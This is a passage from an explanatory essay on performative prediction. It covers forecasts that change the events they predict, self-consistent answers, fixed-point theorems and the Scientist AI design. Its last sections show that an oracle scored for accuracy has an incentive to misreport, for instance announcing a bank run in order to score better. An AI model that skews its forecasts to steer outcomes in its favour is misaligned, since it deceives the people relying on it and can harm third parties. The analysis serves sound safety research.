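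But levels can't prevent loops in which the system's answer affects the event it is about. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp so that it comes on at noon only if the system's released answer to "Will the lamp be on at noon?" is below 0.5. "The lamp is on at noon" is a base-level statement that doesn't mention the system, but its truth depends on the system's answer. The launch also depends on the system's answer, through its effect on investors. The levels ensure that every statement has a definite meaning, but they don't determine which number the system should release.

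### What a reasoner can believe about its own probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies logicians' standard technique for writing self-referential sentences to probabilities. It describes a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the procedure's own probabilities, and revises these probabilities day by day as it computes for longer.

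Logical induction treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 means traders can buy or sell the share at 70 cents. A procedure for setting these prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount.

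Now take the sentence "on day n, my probability for this sentence is below 0.8". If the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.8, the sentence is true and should have probability 1. If the reasoner gives it 0.8 or higher, the sentence is false and should have probability 0. So the reasoner can't assign any probability that equals the sentence's truth value.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, one for each day, each saying that a logical inductor gives it a probability below 0.8 on that day. They prove that these probabilities converge to 0.8. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so the share pays if its own price that day is below 80 cents. At 70 cents everyone should buy it, and at 90 cents everyone should sell. The framework requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so nobody can switch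 abruptly from buying to selling. The price settles so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. To them it looks 80% likely to be just below, which makes 80 cents a fair price.

Someone with enough computing power could calculate the price to many more decimal places and see whether that day's sentence was true. The reasoner assigns 0.8 because it can't do this in time. The share of true sentences in the sequence also keeps returning close to 80%, so 0.8 is a reasonable betting rate even though each sentence is either true or false.

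*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, applies the puzzle to a person. What probability do you give to the claim that at 10am tomorrow you will give this same claim less than 80%? Becoming confident that it is true makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false makes it true. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend who will measure your belief at 10am with a precise brain scanner. Your belief would swing back and forth until it was so close to 80% that you couldn't guess which side the scanner would show.

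They also prove a more general result about introspection. It covers any pattern in the reasoner's own probabilities that a computer can write down efficiently, such as "on these days, my probability for this sentence lies between 0.5 and 0.7". Except when the probability is right at the edge of the range, the reasoner comes to believe the pattern if it holds and disbelieve it if it doesn't, with an error that shrinks to zero. So a reasoner can, in principle, have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

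This success makes the company's question harder to answer, though. If the reasoner's probability is 0.6, its probability for "my probability is 0.8" approaches zero, and the conditional probability is again a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can safely condition on a further statement if that statement is consistent with its axioms. "My probability is 0.8" doesn't meet this condition. The reasoner's probabilities are the output of a computer program, and the axioms are strong enough to prove what the program outputs, so the statement is provably false.

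The result of conditioning on one's future probabilities also depends on how precisely the condition is stated. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner will later give it a probability below 0.5. Conditional on that later probability being exactly 0.5, a logical inductor gives the sentence a very low probability, because the condition makes it false. If the condition is instead that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. A similar ambiguity arises when an oracle rounds to two decimal places. "You reported 0.80" could mean that its estimate was exactly 0.80 or anywhere from 0.795 to 0.805, and these can have very different consequences for an event with a sharp threshold in that range.

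These theorems concern a reasoner's beliefs, and an oracle's report can differ from what it believes. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how long that takes and call their algorithm impractical. They have shown that self-reference need not stop a reasoner from having sensible probabilities, but not how an oracle should judge the effects of reports it won't make.

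### Estimating the reaction to reports nobody has made

Even if the oracle uses a causal model or takes hypothetical reports as inputs, so that f(0.8) is well defined, it still has to find out what f(0.8) is. If it reports 0.6, the launch's success or failure gives a little evidence about f(0.6) but no direct evidence about f(0.8), because the company can't repeat the launch with a different forecast. Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate the reaction function for reports the oracle didn't make, when only the reports it did make ever get an outcome.

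Suppose the company's past reports all lay between 0.5 and 0.7, and the straight line 0.45 + 0.25p fits the results. If a bank lends money to any company whose forecast is above 0.75, the true curve might follow that line up to 0.75 and then jump to 0.8. Both curves fit the past launches equally well. At a report of 0.8, the chance of success is 0.65 without the bank and 0.8 with it, so with the bank a report of 0.8 is also self-consistent. Training a network on these records can't show which curve is right, because the training penalty compares the outcome only with the network's output for the report that was made. The network could return any value for 0.8 without being penalised.

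Random reports take many launches to fill the gap. Suppose the launches are all alike, the company already knows that 60% succeed after a report of 0.6, and it wants to tell whether a report of 0.8 gives 65%. It would need about 360 launches with a report of 0.8 for the difference to reach two standard errors. With the machine that randomises 1% of reports over 101 values, that would take more than three and a half million launches. If the company is willing to assume that the success rate follows a straight line as the report changes, an assumption that rules out the bank case, it can pool all the random reports. About 190 of them, from some 19,000 launches, would then show that the line slopes upward.

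Randomising can also change the reaction it is meant to measure. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome depends on the prediction a person receives and not on the model that produced it. But investors may care where the number came from. If the oracle gives such companies 0.8 only when it is randomising, investors who know this will recognise a report of 0.8 as random and ignore it. The measured chance would then be 0.5, the baseline, even if a sincere report of 0.8 would raise the chance to 0.65.

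Without randomisation, the company has to rely on whatever useful irregularities happen to occur. Besides sharp boundaries between grades, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify one that comes from complicated models. Suppose success depends on a product's features in a simple, smooth way, while the oracle's report is a jagged function of them. If success rates show the same jagged pattern as the reports, the reports probably caused it, because the features alone would have produced a smoother pattern. This works only if the direct effect of the features is simpler than the oracle's formula. It also requires someone to have stored the reports, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge institutions to record predictions as part of their data collection.

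*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that the guarantees fail when a predictor is deterministic and its output changes continuously with its inputs, as in many ordinary forecasting models. For example, if a school system predicts which students will drop out so that teachers can help them, the records mix the accuracy of the predictions with the effect of the help. The survey suggests looking for tests that detect whether predictions have any effect, without requiring a full causal estimate. The company could learn from such a test whether it needs to worry about f, but not what f(0.8) is.

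Bengio and colleagues' toy cases are more promising for new kinds of report, because the designers can choose the numbers. For instance, the designers could show a hundred volunteers a forecast of how many of them will pick the red card, vary the forecast at random, and record what the volunteers do. The experiment would cover the whole range from 0 to 100% without any investor losing money. The results would teach the Predictor how volunteers respond to forecasts about cards, but the paper reports no experiment on whether this carries over to investors.

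Another requirement in the paper would justify carrying it over, namely that every future event share its causal mechanism with some past event. Physical laws are the easy case, since a ball dropped next year will fall as balls fell last year. For the launch, the requirement would mean that investors respond to the oracle's forecast through the same mechanism as they did to analysts' forecasts, and the Predictor can learn that mechanism from old records. The records would suit this purpose because the design stores most texts as acts of communication, with a source and a date, so "an analyst forecast 80%" is an event with possible effects.

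The requirement seems reasonable, but it guarantees only that a matching mechanism existed in the past, not that the data show it operating under the conditions that matter. Investors, for example, have never read a forecast from a system they know to be more accurate than any analyst. Even if they respond by the same rule as before, with trust in the source as one of its inputs, their level of trust would be outside the recorded range. For the same reason, the old data might contain no sign of the bank that lends above 0.75.

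Bengio and colleagues allow designers to add results from the system's own releases to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. Later versions can then learn from real reactions to reports, though again only to the reports that the system made.

Where it has no data, the Predictor is supposed to use a weighted average over causal models. If it gives equal weight to the straight line and to the curve with the bank, its answer for a report of 0.8 is 0.725. This figure fairly summarizes its uncertainty, although neither model gives it. More launches with reports near 0.6 wouldn't improve the answer, because both models predict the same results there.

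## Does a self-consistent answer always exist, and can it be found?

The launch has a self-consistent answer, 0.6, because its reaction function is a gently sloping straight line. Economists and philosophers argued for decades about whether forecasts of human behaviour can in general stay true once people hear them.

### The dispute over public prediction

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can respond to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes flees from Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends. The economist Ludwig von Mises gave a business example in *The Ultimate Foundation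 of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom won't end in a crash before December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Because of a prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father, his parents abandoned him as a baby, and he later killed his father without recognising him. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such cases in 1948 under the name "self-fulfilling prophecy". Since the prophecy came true, the Oedipus effect alone doesn't show that public predictions must fail, although Heitzig groups Popper with Morgenstern among those who denied that correct public prediction was possible.

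In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance. In their model of a single-commodity market, as described in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), suppliers act partly on a published price forecast P, and the market then produces a price R(P). If R is continuous and the price stays within fixed bounds, at least one forecast satisfies R(P) = P. Herbert Simon made the same argument in 1954 for election polls, which may move some voters towards the leader and others towards the underdog. Researchers still disagree about how strong these two effects are, according to *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues), but Simon's argument works for any mixture of them as long as the overall reaction is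 continuous.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is private prediction, which means working out what will happen if nobody hears the forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster must also know R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and thinks this is too much to ask. Suppose investors in the launch example trust the oracle only half as much as we assumed, so that every report moves the chance of success half as far from the baseline. The reaction function becomes 0.475 + 0.125p, and the self-consistent answer falls from 0.6 to about 0.54. An oracle that overestimates its credibility and reports 0.6 will be 5 percentage points too high.

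Palacio-Vera also finds a case where public prediction is easier than private prediction. In a bank run, depositors want to do what other depositors are doing. If they fully believe the forecaster, whichever outcome the forecaster announces, a run or calm, will happen. The forecaster can therefore make a correct public prediction without knowing what would have happened if no prediction had been announced.

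### Why a continuous reaction always has an answer

For a single yes-or-no event, a self-consistent report exists whenever the reaction function is continuous. The function's graph is a curve in a square, with the report along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A report equals the probability it produces wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve can't be below the diagonal at a report of 0 or above it at a report of 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A continuous curve therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

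This covers self-defeating forecasts too. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast probability, because drivers avoid the road when they expect a jam. A forecast of 0.6 is correct, since it leaves the chance at 0.6. A forecast of 0.9 would lower the chance to 0.45, which resembles Morgenstern's problem. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, says that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. Even Holmes could be predictable in this sense if he tossed a coin to choose his station, because a forecast of 50% for Dover would stay correct after Moriarty read it.

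When there are more than two possible outcomes, a report is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The reaction turns each such list into another. If it does so continuously, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one list is left unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues use this theorem to show that a self-consistent answer exists, and a theorem of Banach's to show that it is unique. Banach's theorem requires the probabilities produced by any two reports to be closer together than the reports themselves, by at least some fixed proportion. For a single event, this means that the slope stays between −1 and 1 without getting arbitrarily close to either. The launch has a slope of 0.25, so 0.6 is its only self-consistent answer.

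Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run breaks this condition. Its reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and the last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are self-consistent. The slope at 0.6 is about 1.2. A report slightly above 0.6 produces a probability that is higher still, and one slightly below produces a probability that is lower still. How to choose among several such answers is a separate question.

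### Reactions that jump

Suppose a city closes its flood barrier whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 0.5. The city is certain to flood if the barrier is open and cannot flood if it is closed, so f(p) = 1 for reports up to 0.5 and f(p) = 0 for higher ones. Only 0 and 1 could be self-consistent, since f takes no other values. But a report of 0 leaves the barrier open and the city floods, while a report of 1 closes it and prevents the flood, so no report is self-consistent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the same function to show that a self-consistent prediction need not exist.

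Less extreme versions occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin's public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Suppose students get help if the report is 0.8 or lower, and a student would graduate with probability 0.75 without help and 0.85 with it. No report is correct, because any report up to 0.8 makes the true probability 0.85, and any higher report makes it 0.75. For a weaker student, whose chances are 0.5 without help and 0.6 with it, a report of 0.6 is correct because it leads to help. The problem affects only students whom help would move from below the cutoff to above it.

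A jump in people's reaction can rule out a self-consistent answer only if the jump is downwards. In the previous section, a bank lent to any company with a forecast above 0.75, so the chance of success jumped upwards and the launch gained a second self-consistent answer. Heitzig points out that, by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, a self-consistent answer exists even without continuity if the reaction never goes down as the report goes up. The curve has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and without downward jumps it can do so only by crossing. So forecasts that can only encourage always have a self-consistent answer, however abruptly people respond, but warnings that trigger prevention may have none.

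A crowd's response to a forecast usually changes more smoothly than an institution's. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person has their own threshold for changing course. If ten thousand drivers switch roads at ten thousand different forecasts, a slightly higher report moves only a few of them. A critic of Simon objected that voters come in whole numbers, so vote shares can't vary continuously. That seems a minor problem for an oracle that reports probabilities, because a candidate's chance of winning can vary smoothly if each voter's decision is partly random. A navigation app that reroutes everyone at the same forecast is more worrying, because a small change in the report can move all its users at once.

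It's also hard to tell from the parts of an economy whether the whole economy reacts smoothly enough. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

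Randomising the report can make forecasts correct on average even when no single report is correct. If a machine randomly assigns a report of 0.80 to 55 of 100 students like the one near the cutoff, and 0.81 to the other 45, the average report and the expected graduation rate are both about 80.5%. But each student's report is still wrong, because students with a report of 0.80 graduate 85% of the time and those with 0.81 graduate 75% of the time.

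### Finding the answer

The simplest way to find a self-consistent answer is to start with a number, ask what the chance would be if the oracle reported it, and repeat with the result. For the launch, this led from 0.5 to 0.575 and then to about 0.594. Each answer is a quarter as far from 0.6 as the one before, because the reaction function has a slope of one quarter.

With f(p) = 1 − p, the self-consistent answer is 0.5, but this method may never reach it. A report of 0.2 produces a chance of 0.8, and a report of 0.8 produces a chance of 0.2, so the reports alternate forever. Averaging each report with the chance it produces gives (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 on the first step. A steeper downward slope may need smaller corrections, such as moving a tenth of the way towards the new number each time.

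For one yes-or-no event, a better method follows from the existence proof. The questioner first asks for the event's chance given a report of 0.5. If that chance is above 0.5, a continuous curve must cross the diagonal between 0.5 and 1, and if it is below, between 0 and 0.5. The questioner then asks about the midpoint of that interval and keeps halving in the same way. Ten questions locate a self-consistent answer to within a thousandth. In the bank run, this search finds 0.1 but does not reveal that 0.6 and 0.9 are also self-consistent.

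These are all hypothetical questions, so the company needs an oracle that can answer them accurately, but it doesn't have to publish anything until it has finished. Correcting real forecasts after each public reaction is less dependable. Palacio-Vera reports a 1964 result by the economist Rothschild about crops whose supply responds to expected prices. The price settles after some oscillation if local stability conditions hold and the public forecast is perfect, but it never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

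### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster can still learn a weaker kind of accuracy from real reactions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find accurate predictions of events that the predictions affect, even if a small change in the prediction can cause a jump in the reaction. The forecaster predicts one case after another and sees each outcome. After this training, it predicts each new case with one of its past forecasting rules, picked at random.

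One suitable algorithm adds up its past errors for each candidate report, giving more weight to errors from similar cases that received reports close to the candidate. It then looks for a candidate at which the weighted overestimates and underestimates cancel. If even 1 would be too low by this record, it reports 1, and if even 0 would be too high, it reports 0. This applies the same diagonal argument to the record of errors. The designers can choose a continuous measure of similarity, so the search works whatever the public does.

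Perdomo calls the resulting kind of accuracy performative multicalibration. The designers choose a collection of tests in advance. Each test c gives a weight to every combination of case x and report p. With y as the outcome, the forecasts pass if

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε

for every test in the collection. A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only whether the average report matches the average outcome. Another test might count only software companies, or put more weight on high reports.

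Perdomo's bound on the average error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For 100 tests, it is about 0.02 after a million cases, with 95% confidence. The average includes cases the test ignores, so if a test counts only a tenth of all cases, the error within that group could be about 0.2.

Passing these tests requires much less than giving a self-consistent answer to one question. Perdomo gives an example in which the chance of the event is p + 0.01 if the reported probability p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no report is self-consistent. But a forecaster who randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it can come as close as desired to passing every continuous test, because such a test gives the two reports nearly equal weight and their errors cancel. Alternating between two reports also works for the flood barrier, where every report would be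 wrong by about 0.5.

Such forecasts can also be uninformative. In Perdomo's example, the alternating forecaster has an average squared error of about 0.25. Always reporting 0 would reduce this to 0.01, because a report of 0 makes the event very unlikely.

So the theorem answers Morgenstern if "correct" means right on average over many forecasts, as judged by tests chosen beforehand. It doesn't guarantee that a company's forecast for a single launch will still be right after investors read it.

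### Many forecasts at once

Suppose the oracle publishes forecasts for a thousand companies and investors compare them before deciding where to put their money. Each company's chance then depends on all thousand reports. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees a self-consistent list if the reaction is continuous, but the halving search no longer works, because learning that one report is too low doesn't show how to change the other 999.

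*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty with a number ρ. For forecasts under squared error, ρ is the largest ratio of a change in outcomes to the change in reports that caused it. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly feeding the answers back in converges to a self-consistent list. If ρ is even slightly above 1, finding even an approximately self-consistent list is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for these problems and doubt that one exists.

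The result holds even when each outcome is a linear function of the reports. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on that doubt, that any method that tries out lists and sees what they lead to needs exponentially many trials in the worst case. But these are worst cases among problems with many dimensions. A question about one launch has one dimension, and ten hypothetical questions are enough. I expect many real markets to be easier than the worst case too, though the theorem doesn't show this.

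Randomising gets around the obstacle here too. Farina and Perdomo show that many ordinary learning methods produce a series of models whose random mixture is stable, meaning that no single alternative would have predicted the resulting data better. For example, suppose the forecaster for the flood barrier always reports the average of all past outcomes, starting from a guess of 0.2. The reports run 0.2, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, and the city floods every second time. The reports approach 0.5, which matches the long-run frequency of floods but is the wrong forecast on every occasion. A forecaster who used only the latest outcome would swing between 0 and 1 forever.

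Farina and Perdomo's later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), greatly reduces the number of models that developers have to release along the way. It also shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixtures it finds gives a single stable model. When ρ is above 1, developers may have to keep the random mixture.

### What Scientist AI would release

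Bengio and colleagues require released numbers to be self-consistent by the Predictor's estimate, Q. They write this "performative prediction consistency constraint" as

q = Q(event | context, do(released answer = q))

Circularity arises only when the Scaffold chooses a number to release. The Predictor's task isn't circular, because "how likely is the event if the system releases 0.8?" has one correct answer given the data and the prior. Even a self-consistent number may be inaccurate, because it only has to match the Predictor's estimate, which may be wrong about how people will react.

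Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no solution. In that case, the Scaffold can release a number that approximately minimises the residual, the gap between the two sides of the equation. If the Predictor knows the reaction functions exactly, the results for the three examples are as follows.

| Example | Number with the smallest residual | Chance once people read it | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
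| Launch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Student near the cutoff | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Flood barrier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The fallback is reasonable for the student, since a forecast that is 5 points off is still useful, but it is dangerous for the flood barrier. A report of 0.5 leaves the barrier open and has a residual of 0.5. A report of 0.51 saves the city but has a residual of 0.51. Minimising the residual therefore selects 0.5, and the city floods. The guardrail might not block this, because if the barrier would also stay open without a report, releasing 0.5 adds no harm. A limit on the acceptable residual would stop the system from releasing the forecast, but the city would still flood. The city needs to be told that a flood is certain with the barrier open and impossible with it closed, and a single probability can't express that.

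Finite precision is a smaller complication. If the system releases eight binary digits, the available values are multiples of 1/256, and 0.6 isn't one of them. The nearest is 154/256, or about 0.6016, which produces a chance of about 0.6004. If the Predictor rounds its estimate to the same precision, it also returns 154/256, and the constraint holds exactly. Coarse precision also makes the search easier, because the Scaffold can test all 255 values between 0 and 1.

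Rounding can also remove a solution. Suppose the chance is 0.99 − p for reports up to 0.99, and the system releases two decimal places. The exact answer is 0.495. Releasing 0.49 produces a chance of 0.50, and releasing 0.50 produces a chance of 0.49, so the release is always off by at least 0.01. This error can be larger when the reaction is steeper. If the chance falls continuously from 1 to 0 as the report goes from 0.503 to 0.507, a self-consistent answer exists in that range, but the nearest two-decimal releases are 0.50, which makes the event certain, and 0.51, which makes it impossible. More digits would solve this if people saw them. If a newspaper rounds every forecast to the nearest ten per cent before printing it, its readers' reaction will jump at 0.45 and 0.55 however many digits the system releases.

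## Would an oracle scored for accuracy give the self-consistent answer?

In LawZero's design, separate code searches for a self-consistent number. A simpler design lets the oracle choose its own report and scores that report against what happens. Suppose the company uses the Brier score to do this for the launch. An oracle that can compute the reaction function and picks the report with the lowest expected penalty will report 0.65. The launch then succeeds with probability 0.6125, so the report is almost four percentage points too high. A report of 0.6 would have matched the resulting probability exactly.

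### How a false report can score better

Once the report affects the event, both parts of the expected Brier penalty depend on it:

expected penalty = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part, for inaccuracy, is zero at any self-consistent answer. The second, for uncertainty, is highest, at 0.25, when the event has an even chance, and it falls towards zero as the event becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. For the launch, f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, which gives these figures:

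| Report | Chance of success | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |

The more optimistic forecast makes success more likely, so the outcome is easier to predict. This lowers the penalty slightly more than the inaccuracy raises it.

The oracle can lower its expected penalty by exaggerating slightly, because its report gives it a stake in the launch. If it reports 0.6, its penalty is 0.16 if the launch succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, a difference of 0.2. Raising the report by a small amount d raises the chance of success by 0.25d, which reduces the expected penalty by 0.2 × 0.25d = 0.05d. The exaggeration also adds 0.5d² to the expected penalty, but for small d this is less than the reduction. The expected penalty is lowest at d = 0.05.

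The company would find this hard to notice, because it would need about 675 launches for which the oracle reported 0.65 before the gap between 65% and 61.25% reached two standard errors.

If a higher reported probability makes the event less likely, the oracle understates the probability instead. In the traffic jam example, the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5p. The self-consistent answer is also 0.6, but the best-scoring report is 0.575. Fewer drivers then avoid the road, which raises the chance of a jam to 0.6125. In both examples, the event is already more likely than not, and the oracle's report makes it even more likely.

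The standard theory excludes such cases by assumption. Boeken and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that most work on eliciting honest predictions still depends on predictions having no effect.

### Stronger reactions and a bank run

Suppose investors respond twice as strongly, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The self-consistent answer is still 0.6, but the expected penalty simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. The oracle therefore announces that success is certain, and the launch succeeds 80% of the time. Its expected penalty is 0.2, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent answer.

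Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a formula for such cases. If the reaction is a straight line with slope b, less than one half, and the self-consistent answer is p\*, the report with the lowest expected Brier penalty is

p\* + b(p\* − 0.5)/(1 − 2b)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. For the original launch, this adds 0.25 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.05 to the self-consistent answer. The distortion grows slowly at first and then very fast as the slope approaches one half. It also grows as the self-consistent answer moves away from 0.5, where the oracle has no stake.

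Chan also considers reactions in which a confident forecast makes the event less predictable. If the oracle reports that a candidate is almost certain to win, for example, her supporters may stay at home. In such cases, the oracle shifts its reports towards 50%.

The bank run example from Oesterheld and colleagues has three self-consistent answers, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At these reports, only the uncertainty part of the penalty remains, which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6. So the oracle scores equally well whether it gives the forecast that leaves the bank probably safe or the one that probably ruins it.

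The oracle can do better than either of these by announcing a run with certainty. The chance of a run is then 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, and the expected penalty is 0.054² + 0.946 × 0.054 = 0.054, the lowest available. The best report on the calm side is about 0.03, which leaves an 8.2% chance of a run and a penalty of about 0.078. An oracle that minimizes its expected penalty would therefore announce the run, which lowers the penalty by 0.024 compared with the best calm report and makes a run more than eleven times as likely.

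The oracle would do this because depositors respond slightly more reliably to an extreme warning than to an extreme reassurance, not because it prefers bank runs. If the curve were reversed, the same oracle would report that the bank was perfectly safe. Heitzig was concerned that a scored predictor would choose whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it, but here a report that isn't self-consistent scores better than any self-fulfilling one.

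The logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty for certainty that turns out to be wrong. An oracle scored this way would not announce that a run was certain, but it would still push the bank towards one.

| Example | Self-consistent answers | Best report, Brier | Chance then | Best report, logarithmic | Chance then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Traffic jam | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.61 | 0.575 | 0.61 |
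| Launch, stronger reaction | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Bank run | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

These examples involve one forecast and one event. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about an AI that maximises the accuracy of its predictions over the long term.

### Why no proper scoring rule avoids the problem

A better scoring rule can't entirely remove the incentive. The reason involves the oracle's stake, g(p), which is its score if the event happens minus its score if the event doesn't, after a report of p. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, the stake is 2p − 1.

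Under any strictly proper rule, the stake has to increase with the report. Otherwise an oracle that thought an event was more likely would have no reason to report a higher number. The stake can therefore be zero for at most one report. If it were zero for every report, the oracle would get the same score whatever it reported and whatever happened, so it would have no reason to be accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues derive a condition that holds at the best-scoring report, as long as that report is strictly between 0 and 1 and the functions are smooth. For a single yes-or-no event it is

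p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function and g′(p) is the rate at which the stake grows as the report rises. When the forecast has no influence, misreporting by a small amount d lowers the expected score by about g′(p)d²/2. So the error is large when people respond strongly or the oracle has a large stake, and small when misreporting lowers the score sharply. For the Brier score, the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5). In the launch example, both sides equal 0.0375: the left is 0.65 − 0.6125 and the right is 0.25 × 0.15.

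The paper proves that for every strictly proper rule, and every answer strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that answer is the only self-consistent one but another report scores better. The proof starts with a public so credulous that f(p) = p, which makes every report correct. If the answer is 0.6, for example, any strictly proper rule then gives some other report a higher expected score than a report of 0.6. If the public is slightly less credulous, with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.97(p − 0.6), only 0.6 is self-consistent, but the scores hardly change. Under the Brier score, a report of 1 leads to a chance of 0.988 and an expected penalty of 0.012, compared with 0.24 for a report of 0.6. Other rules may need a slope even closer to 1 before a false report outscores 0.6.

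This leaves open whether such reactions are rare. According to a second theorem, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. By the condition above, the error at a best-scoring report in that range can be zero only if the reaction is exactly flat or the stake is exactly zero there, and a randomly drawn curve has probability 0 of producing that coincidence.

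However, people sometimes react the same way to a whole range of reports. In the example of the strong or weak product, investors respond only to whether the report is at least 0.5, so changing it from 0.9 to 0.92 has no effect on them. An oracle scored for accuracy would report 0.9 for the strong product and 0.2 for the weak one, and both reports are self-consistent. It could raise the weak product's chance to 0.3 by reporting at least 0.5, but its expected penalty would rise from 0.16 to at least 0.25. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the error is, and it could be too small to matter.

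### How large the errors can be

The same condition limits the error. Under the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, which is never more than 0.5 in size, so the report misses the true chance by at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times that slope. (The paper states these limits as distances between lists of probabilities, which for two outcomes makes them larger by a factor of √2.)

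The oracle gives almost the same report for the launch under both scores because they behave alike near 0.5. They differ near 0 and 1, where the logarithmic score penalizes lies much more heavily.

Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best report for straight-line reactions with slopes from 0 to 1 and self-consistent answers from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, some reactions produce errors that reach the limit. With a slope of 0.25, the limit is 12.5 percentage points. For a launch with f(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p, an oracle under the Brier score would reach that limit by reporting that success was certain when the chance was 87.5%. At slopes above 0.5, the largest errors shrink again because the outcome follows the report more closely and the oracle can't report more than 1.

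A report can have a small error and still be far from the self-consistent answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reaction function is 0.024 at a report of 0, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, then stays flat. The only self-consistent answer is 0.8. Under the Brier score, the oracle does best by reporting 0, which makes the true chance 0.024. Someone checking its record would find nearly accurate forecasts and no sign that a report of 0.8 would have made the event more than thirty times as likely.

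The team also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, in which each outcome's probability depended on the whole list of reported probabilities, and searched for the list with the best Brier score. The search finished in 948 cases. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities, averaged 0.10, and the middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another has an error of about 0.10. The average distance from the self-consistent list was 0.15.

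Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that substantial errors are common in this toy setting. But the random reactions gave forecasts a lot of influence. The strongest response to a change in the report was mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 times the size of the change, which is more than in the launch example. If each point of change in the report moves the outcome by only a hundredth of a point, the error under the Brier score can't exceed half a percentage point. The researchers also calculated what a perfect score-maximiser would do, rather than training an AI system and observing its forecasts.

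### Scoring rules built for the purpose

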